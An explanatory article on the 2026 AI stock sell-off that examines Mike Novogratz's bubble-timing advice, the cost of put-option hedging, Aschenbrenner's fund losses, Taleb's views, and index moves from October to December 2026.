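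New shares can lower stock prices because investors may have to sell other shares to buy them. Novogratz estimated that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would need at most $150 billion in new money. That is about a quarter of 1% of the value of the companies in the S&P 500, which were worth more than $60 trillion in October.

The effect on prices could be several times larger. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar investors take out of American shares lowers the market's total value by about five dollars, because most funds are slow to buy when others sell. On that estimate, raising $150 billion would lower share prices by a little over 1%, and the shares that investors sell would fall further. A drop of that size would not end a bubble. The companies would also spend much of the money on computing, which would help Nvidia's sales.

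The shares that the companies' existing owners hold are a bigger danger. The three companies were worth about $4 trillion together, so $150 billion would be less than 4% of their shares. Founders, employees and early investors usually promise not to sell for about six months after an IPO. If they then sold a quarter of the remaining shares and took the money out of the stock market, they would withdraw nearly $1 trillion, and by the same estimate the whole market would fall by about 8%. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson argued in 2003 that the end of such restrictions helped burst the dot-com bubble by letting insiders sell on a huge scale. An investor worried about this would watch the date when insiders can start selling.

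The study of 40 run-ups found a link between new shares and crashes, which supports this part of Novogratz's argument. But the link may exist because managers sell shares when they think the price is too high, in which case the sales are a sign of overpricing and only partly a cause of the fall.

### What a put costs

Since neither price rises nor symbols date the end reliably, an investor who wants to stay in might pay for protection. The price of a put option depends mainly on how long it lasts and how volatile the share is. Volatility here means the standard deviation of the yearly return, a measure of how widely returns spread around their average. For a put "at the money", meaning that it gives the right to sell at today's price, a good approximation is

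cost as a share of the price = 0.4 × volatility × √(years).

The formula sets the fair price of a put equal to its average payout. The put pays the size of the fall if the share drops, and nothing if it rises. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average payout is 0.4 times the standard deviation. With volatility of 30%, the standard deviation over six months is 30% × √0.5, or about 21%, so the fair price is about 8.5% of the share price.

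Covering a full year with two consecutive six-month puts therefore costs about 17%. That would take more than half of a 30% gain and turn a 15% gain into a small loss. The approximation ignores interest, which lowers the price of puts. With cash paying 4.5%, the six-month put would cost a little over 7%.

Because the cost grows with the square root of time, a put that lasts four times as long costs only twice as much. A one-year put costs 12% and a two-year put costs 17%, the same as two six-month puts bought one after the other, which cover only one year. This supports Novogratz's advice in May to buy long-dated puts. The disadvantage is that the guaranteed price is fixed on the first day. If a share rises from $100 to $200 and then drops to $110, a two-year put at $100 pays nothing.

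The next table compares several ways to invest in or bet against a $100 share for a year, assuming a one-year put costs $12 and cash pays 4.5%.

| Plan | Share rises 30% | Share doesn't move | Share falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the share | +$30 | $0 | –$50 |
| Buy the share and a put | +$18 | –$12 | –$12 |
| Put $50 in the share and $50 in cash | +$17 | +$2 | –$23 |
| Buy only the put | –$12 | –$12 | +$38 |
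| Short the share | –$30 | $0 | +$50 |

Buying half as much is the simplest protection. It gives up about as much of the gain as the put does and costs far less in a year when prices barely move, but in a crash the investor loses nearly twice as much as with the put.

Whether the put is worth $12 depends on the chance of a crash. If the only possible outcomes are a 30% gain and a 50% loss, the put pays $50 in a crash, so it is good value if the chance of a crash is above 24%. Buying the put also raises the crash risk at which cash becomes the better choice from 32% to 45%. But if most investors thought a crash that likely, the put would cost much more than $12. Puts are therefore useful to someone who fears a crash more than most investors do, whereas Novogratz said investors' fears were premature.

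A put that covers only large falls is cheaper. With the same volatility, the standard option formula gives a value of about $3.50 for a one-year right to sell the share for $80. This put would pay $30 if the share halved and nothing if it fell by 20%. In practice, such puts usually cost more than the formula suggests, because many investors want insurance against crashes and few want to sell it.

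Short sellers face the worst timing problem. Someone who shorted each of the 21 industries that later crashed, as soon as it met the conditions for a run-up, would have been down an average of 30% at the peak. On computer hardware in 1999, the loss would have reached 113%, more than the value of the shares sold, and might have bankrupted the investor before the crash. Put buyers face a timing problem too. The average peak came six months after the run-up met the conditions, so a six-month put bought then would often have expired just as the fall began.

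Investors can also try to protect themselves without options, by planning to sell if prices fall by, say, 20%. This costs nothing at first, but investors who sell can miss a rebound. The Nasdaq fell by almost 30% between July and October 1998, then rose to more than three times its low. It fell by 24% between December 2024 and April 2025, and anyone who sold at the first close more than 20% below the peak missed a rise of about 77% by the day of Novogratz's speech. The rule works only if the investor also has a plan for buying back, usually at a higher price.

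### Aschenbrenner's puts

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, had disclosed $8.46 billion of put exposure, but that was not the amount it had spent on the puts or could lose on them.

Large American investors must report the value of the shares their options cover. A fund that buys puts on a million shares trading at $200 each therefore reports $200 million. If the puts last six months and guarantee the current price, and volatility is 30%, they cost about $17 million, which is the most the fund can lose. On the same assumptions, $8.46 billion of exposure would have cost about $720 million. The real figure could be far from that, because the filing doesn't give the guaranteed prices or expiry dates. It also doesn't show whether the puts were a bet on a crash or insurance for other investments.

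The fund's later losses suggest that it had a lot to insure. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). In July, AI investments it had made partly with borrowed money triggered margin calls, in which lenders demand more cash or collateral. The fund nearly collapsed and had to sell a large part of its listed shares to Griffin's firm, Citadel. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* also attributes the loss to borrowing.

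The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September. If both figures are on the same basis, its investors' money had grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Gains and losses that large are hard to produce without heavy borrowing. A fund that owns $300 of shares for every $100 of its investors' money loses 65% of that money when the shares fall about 22%. The loss came in a quarter that ended days before the Nasdaq set a new record, so an investor with enough debt can be ruined without a crash in the wider market.

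Klotter (2026) claimed in *13F-Filing*, an article for the German magazine Börse Online, that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026 and had only nine positions left. The claimed loss is inconsistent with the fund's letter to investors. He may have treated a drop in the value of the fund's reported holdings as a loss, although much of that drop would have come from the fund selling them.

Whether the fund's puts made or lost money, they were not enough to prevent the margin calls. Aschenbrenner told investors he had since adopted a more cautious approach: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." That rule is sensible for anyone investing in a bubble, but an investor who borrows heavily can't follow it.

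### Taleb's advice

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and author of *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and extreme events, also spoke at the Greenwich forum that October. He thought the danger of an extreme fall in share prices was higher than ever. But he advised investors to build permanent protection into their portfolios instead of betting on forecasts, according to 金融界, a Chinese financial site.

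Taleb was also sceptical of betting on a fall because of an alarming event. He told Bloomberg Television that the stock market is a trap that keeps rising and drawing in money until its risks become critical, and that it tends to hurt the largest number of people, including those who have hedged. InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he called people who buy anything connected with AI naive, because the pioneers of a new technology rarely make the money. He suggested looking instead at infrastructure and at companies that use AI to become more efficient. The account appears to merge two computer pioneers, Clive Sinclair and Adam Osborne, into one man, so its details may be unreliable.

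Taleb's advice fits the evidence on timing better than Novogratz's does, since permanent protection doesn't require anyone to recognise when a bubble is ending. But Taleb advises Universa Investments, which sells protection against crashes, so he has an interest in the advice, as Novogratz does in AI. Universa's founder, Mark Spitznagel, warned in September that the AI boom might last a while longer but a huge crash was coming, according to East Money's *知名黑天鹅基金创始人预言* (2026).

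The reports of Taleb's remarks also don't give a price for the protection, and cost is the main difficulty. Cheap puts against very large falls can lose money year after year, and clients get tired of paying. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, ended its arrangement with Universa at the start of 2020 because of the cost. Share prices collapsed in the pandemic a few weeks later, and CalPERS missed a payout that Bloomberg put at more than $1 billion.

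## What markets did from October to December 2026

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite set records on the day Novogratz spoke, and neither seems to have closed higher in the next two months. By 4 December the S&P 500 had lost 6.7% and the Nasdaq 12.4%. A listener who waited for his exit signals would probably have stayed invested throughout, because the dollar rose and Treasury yields fell.

### From the record to 4 December

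The decline began slowly. On 14 October the S&P 500 fell 1.1%, its worst day since July, after a report that inflation had accelerated in September. By 20 October, investors were moving money from AI shares into healthcare, property and smaller companies. The Dow was higher that day than on the day of the speech, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026).

The losses then grew. Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October after its search advertising grew more slowly than investors expected, according to Landymore's *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (2026). On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, The Next Web reported. The index company MSCI calculated that AI shares worldwide lost more than $6 trillion between 30 September and 6 November, according to International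 Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026).

Prices partly recovered before the worst week, which began on Monday 16 November. Nvidia published excellent third-quarter results on Tuesday, but its shares slipped. On Wednesday, Anthropic finalised the largest IPO ever, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Many investors hoped it would end the sell-off, but Anthropic's shares fell 12% on Friday. The Nasdaq lost 10% over the week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, and Croucher put the loss for the companies listed there at more than $4 trillion.

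Jensen Huang, who had run Nvidia since co-founding it, resigned as chief executive in November amid what Croucher describes as a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese asset. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week of 16 November. They soared after the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, but the scrutiny continued because some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China.

The rebound was broad. By 2 December the Dow had risen for seven trading days in a row, according to the German market report *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), and had nearly returned to its level on the day of the speech. AI shares regained much less of what they had lost.

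AI stocks fell again on 4 December. Nvidia lost 7.8% after the news site Semafor reported that the company would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report with regulators. The day before, senators had questioned Huang about the chips in China. The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue target. Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and CoreWeave was down 12% an hour before the close. But more S&P 500 shares were rising than falling at that point, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

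Reporters often write "the Nasdaq" without specifying which index they mean. The Nasdaq 100 covers about a hundred of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, while the Nasdaq Composite also includes thousands of smaller ones.

| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nasdaq 100 | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,818.93 | 27,599.79 | – | 5.28% |
| 20 October | 7,712.57 | 26,424.82 | – | just under 5.12% |
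| 5 November | – | 24,315 | – | – |
| 20 November | about 6,955 | – | about 25,240 | near 5% |
| 3 December | 7,405.98 | 24,773.02 | about 27,610 | 5.08% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 24,186.78 | about 26,890 | 5.02% |

The approximate figures come from the tickers above two 24/7 Wall St. pieces, *Jordi Visser on the AI selloff* (2026) and *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026), and can differ slightly from official closes.

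### What a buyer on 6 October had lost

The next table shows what $10,000 invested at the close on the day of the speech had become, ignoring dividends, fees and tax.

| Investment | Date of latest figure | Change | Value of the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at 4.5% a year | 4 December | +0.7% | $10,070 |
| Dow Jones | 4 December | –1.5% | $9,850 |
| S&P 500 | 4 December | –6.7% | $9,330 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 4 December | –12.4% | $8,760 |
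| Nasdaq 100 (estimate) | 4 December | about –13% | about $8,700 |
| Galaxy (estimate) | 12 November | about –28% | about $7,200 |
| Nvidia (estimate) | 20 November | about –40% | about $6,000 |

The Nasdaq 100 estimate assumes the index was 11% to 13% higher than the Composite on 6 October, as it was at other times that autumn.

Nvidia's shares fell by about a fifth, from roughly $237 to $186.64, by early November. If they were still near that price on 13 November, the 23% fall the following week left someone who had bought at $237 with about 60% of their money (0.79 × 0.77 = 0.61). The shares recovered some of the loss when Huang returned. But even if they gained 30% between 20 November and 3 December, the drop on 4 December would have left that buyer down by more than a quarter.

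Galaxy's shares traded at about $14.73 on 12 November (Bannon, 2026, *Galaxy Digital (NASDAQ:GLXY) Shares Gap Down*). Their average over the previous fifty trading days was $20.33, and the estimate assumes the price on 6 October was close to that. An insider had sold at $27.03 as recently as 9 September. The shares fell even though Galaxy's third-quarter profit was nearly three times what analysts had forecast. Because of his stake in the company, Novogratz probably lost more money than anyone he persuaded.

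Reversing a loss takes a larger percentage gain. The Nasdaq Composite had to rise 14% from its close on 4 December to return to its record, and an investment that has lost 40% has to rise 67% to recover.

Long-dated puts, which Novogratz had recommended in May, would have helped a great deal. Nvidia's shares swing more than the market, so a one-year at-the-money put might have cost 18% of the share price, rather than the 12% in the earlier example. That is expensive, but it would have limited the loss to that amount.

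### Shares and the dollar

Tiarsmith's summary lists the three exit signals without saying where Novogratz gave them, so they may come from an earlier interview rather than the Greenwich panel.

When American shares and the dollar fall together, foreign investors lose on both. Suppose a European fund owns $100 million of American shares when a dollar is worth one euro. If the shares fall 10% and the dollar falls 10% against the euro, the holding is worth €81 million. The fund has lost 19%, while an American with the same shares has lost 10%. The fund has more reason to sell, and if it converts the proceeds to euros, it pushes down both shares and the dollar.

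On 16 November 2026, the S&P 500 fell nearly 2% while the dollar, the yen and Treasury bonds all rose, according to Spivak's *Markets Are Starting to Act Like They Fear a Crisis is Ahead* (2026). By 20 November, the dollar was at its highest since 2 April 2025, according to Walsh's *Michael Hartnett Sees Wall Street Hard Landing Risk Forecast Shift* (2026).

The economist Robin Brooks thought the rising dollar was a danger, though an investor watching only for a falling dollar would have found it reassuring. Many investors borrow dollars to buy higher-yielding assets in emerging markets (a carry trade). When the dollar rises, their debts grow relative to what they own, and some have to sell. In *Dollar Trading Flashes Red* (2026), published on 25 November, Brooks called the dollar's strength "the one constant across markets" and blamed the Federal Reserve for talking about higher rates while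 oil prices were tumbling.

The signal had also misled investors before. Shares fell sharply in April 2025 after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and Fortune (2025) reported that the dollar and Treasuries then sold off together. Investors who sold shares at that point missed the long rally that followed.

### Bond yields and inflation

The ten-year Treasury yield fell by about a quarter of a percentage point between the speech and 4 December. Someone who had bought ten-year Treasuries instead of AI shares would have gained nearly 3%, including interest. A jump in yields would instead lower the value of distant profits and raise costs for companies that have to borrow.

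Bond yields had jumped earlier. By August they had passed an informal limit that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was trying to defend. That month the economist Steve Hanke told Fortune (2026) that "the bond vigilantes have come out of hibernation", referring to investors who sell government debt to punish policies they dislike. If that jump counts as a spike, Novogratz's own exit signal had already appeared when he told people to buy.

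Tiarsmith wrote on 19 October that two of the three signals had been triggered since the panel. Tiarsmith cited inflation reaching 3.7%, Nvidia falling 6% and the odds of a Fed rate rise climbing to 42%. None of these is one of the signals. Higher inflation and expected rate rises can push up long-term yields, but the ten-year yield was lower on 19 October than on the day of the speech.

By 4 December traders saw about a 95% chance that the Fed would raise rates at its meeting on 8 and 9 December. They expected two more rises in 2027, down from three before a report that morning showed that the economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November. The Fed sets short-term rates, but the ten-year yield depends on what investors expect over a decade, so it can fall when they think higher rates now will lead to lower inflation and slower growth later.

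Shares can also lose value while the yield holds steady, if expected inflation falls. In the earlier example, a share that will pay $3 next year is worth $100 if investors require a 9% return and the payment grows 6% a year. If expected inflation falls by half a point, so that the payment grows only 5.5% a year, and investors still require 9%, the share is worth $3 / 0.035, or about $86. Brooks argued that something like this was happening, because real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) were rising sharply.

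### Foreign sales of Treasuries

Foreigners own roughly $9 trillion of US government debt. If they sold a large part of it and took the money home, yields would rise and the dollar would fall, so this signal could cause the other two.

It is also the hardest to use, because the US Treasury publishes its main monthly figures on foreign holdings about six weeks after the month ends. The October figures were not due until mid-December. A weekly Fed figure arrives sooner but covers only the Treasuries that the Fed holds for foreign central banks and other official institutions. The rising dollar and falling yields make a rush of foreign selling unlikely, though some foreigners may have sold while Americans bought.

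Commentators disagreed somewhat about how well Treasuries were protecting investors. tastylive, the financial site that published Spivak's article, described a classic flight to safety. A week later Brady (2026), in *The stock market faces a worrying scenario*, warned of a sell-off without one. Yields had fallen only modestly while the S&P 500 had lost 11%, so Treasuries had offered some protection, but less than investors might have expected given the size of the fall.

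Novogratz's May signal, a symbolic IPO, came closer to the turning point, but it was also ambiguous. An investor who sold when SpaceX listed in the summer would have sold too early, before the October records. One who waited for Anthropic to list would have sold too late, six weeks after the records, and one who waited for OpenAI would still have been waiting.

No public comment by Novogratz on the fall had been found by 5 December, so it isn't clear whether he still thought investors should buy. He may have discussed the fall on his podcast or with Galaxy's shareholders.

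### Was it a panic?

Dan Ives, the technology analyst, called the November fall a "panic driven sell-off" and said selling was the wrong move. He blamed a "perfect storm" that included the election results, opposition to data centres, Huang's exit and the Fed. He argued that investors were ignoring how much AI would change the economy, and that they could now buy the likely winners more cheaply.

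Nvidia's results and the rebound after 20 November support Novogratz. Jordi Visser, an investor with more than thirty years' experience, also thought companies' underlying businesses were intact. He said professional investors could no longer judge what shares would be worth in two to four years, partly because a wave of cyberattacks, which he linked to AI, had shaken their confidence.

But after the midterms, Ives himself had moved his forecast for the peak in AI spending growth to an earlier year. If the new forecast was right, some of the fall in Nvidia's price was a reasonable response to bad news.

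### Was it about financing?

Croucher argued instead that investors were judging how companies pay for AI rather than the technology itself. Nvidia's results contained no bad surprises, and one company's leadership crisis could not explain a fall across the market. But the industry, Croucher argued, had come to depend on lenders at a time when borrowing was no longer cheap.

The fall in Treasury yields doesn't necessarily contradict this, because companies pay a spread, or extra interest, on top of the Treasury yield. If a data-centre company's spread rises from one percentage point to two while the ten-year yield falls from 5.28% to 5.02%, its borrowing cost rises from 6.28% to 7.02%. Croucher advised investors to watch the spreads on the hyperscalers' debt, which would test the explanation better than share prices do.

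Jack Selby, a venture capitalist and longtime business partner of Peter Thiel, said on 11 November that SoftBank and Oracle were early warning signs for AI investment, and that Oracle was more exposed because of its debt. Share prices give this some support. On 4 December, Oracle fell to a three-year low, and SoftBank went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in a single day in Tokyo. But both companies also depend heavily on OpenAI, so investors may have been reacting to OpenAI's disappointing sales rather than to debt.

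Slower spending might help some shareholders. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, told Reuters that it would "extend the cycle" and could leave the hyperscalers with more cash. Nvidia's shareholders would welcome slower spending much less.

### Was the bubble bursting?

Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN in mid-November that AI was "already a bubble". He expected heavy investment in a new technology to plateau and then retreat, as it had before, and was unsure only whether the result would be a mild recession or something worse. He didn't say when this would happen, so his warning is compatible with Novogratz's first premise, and even with another year of rising prices.

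Selby said Anthropic's IPO might mark the peak of the boom, according to 东方财富网's *硅谷资深投资人警告：Anthropic上市或成AI泡沫破裂导火索* (2026). He said more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue was non-recurring, so customers could leave if a rival caught up, and that Chinese models were only six to nine months behind. He also feared a chain of price falls as restrictions on selling by early shareholders expired.

Landymore blamed the 12% fall in Anthropic's shares on insiders selling. If restrictions on selling covered most of the insiders' shares, as they usually do, the larger sales Selby feared had yet to happen. Selby had been calling AI a bubble for more than a year, and when he spoke, the main indexes had been below their records for five weeks.

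There was also some evidence of weaker demand. Many companies had limited their spending on AI or switched some work to cheaper Chinese models. The economist Anna Wong argued that a 50% drop in the price of using Anthropic's models showed that AI was becoming a commodity. A company that halves its price has to sell twice as much to keep the same revenue, but it may still do well if its costs have also halved.

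OpenAI's figures were the most worrying. At the end of November its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. That was still higher than in the third quarter, when it took in $10 billion, or $40 billion at a yearly rate. If growth doesn't resume, that will damage the case for AI shares more than anything that happened to Nvidia in November, because the building boom depends on customers paying much more in future.

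### Why two months can't settle it

Someone who bought the Nasdaq Composite on 4 December got 14% more of it for the same money than someone who bought on 6 October. Even if prices reach new records, the earlier buyer will still own less.

October to December 2026 is too short a period to show whether a bubble has ended. The table compares how far prices had fallen two months after each of five peaks.

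| Index and peak | Change after two months | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei 225, December 1989 | –11% | Fell 82% from its peak by 2009 |
| Nasdaq Composite, July 1998 | about –17% | Set a new record before the end of 1998 |
| Nasdaq Composite, March 2000 | –33% | Fell 78% from its peak by 2002 |
| S&P 500, October 2007 | –4% | Fell 57% from its peak by 2009 |
| Nasdaq Composite, October 2026 | –12% | Not yet known |

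The early fall was larger in 1998, when the boom continued, than in 1989 or 2007, when the boom had ended. An investor judging by the first two months would have sold in 1998 and probably held on in 2007.

A loss also doesn't prove that the bet was a bad one. In the earlier example, where a buyer could gain 30% or lose 50%, buying was worthwhile if the chance of the loss was below 32%. A buyer who correctly put that chance at 25% would still lose one time in four. Novogratz never gave a probability, so nobody can check whether this loss was bad luck or bad judgement.
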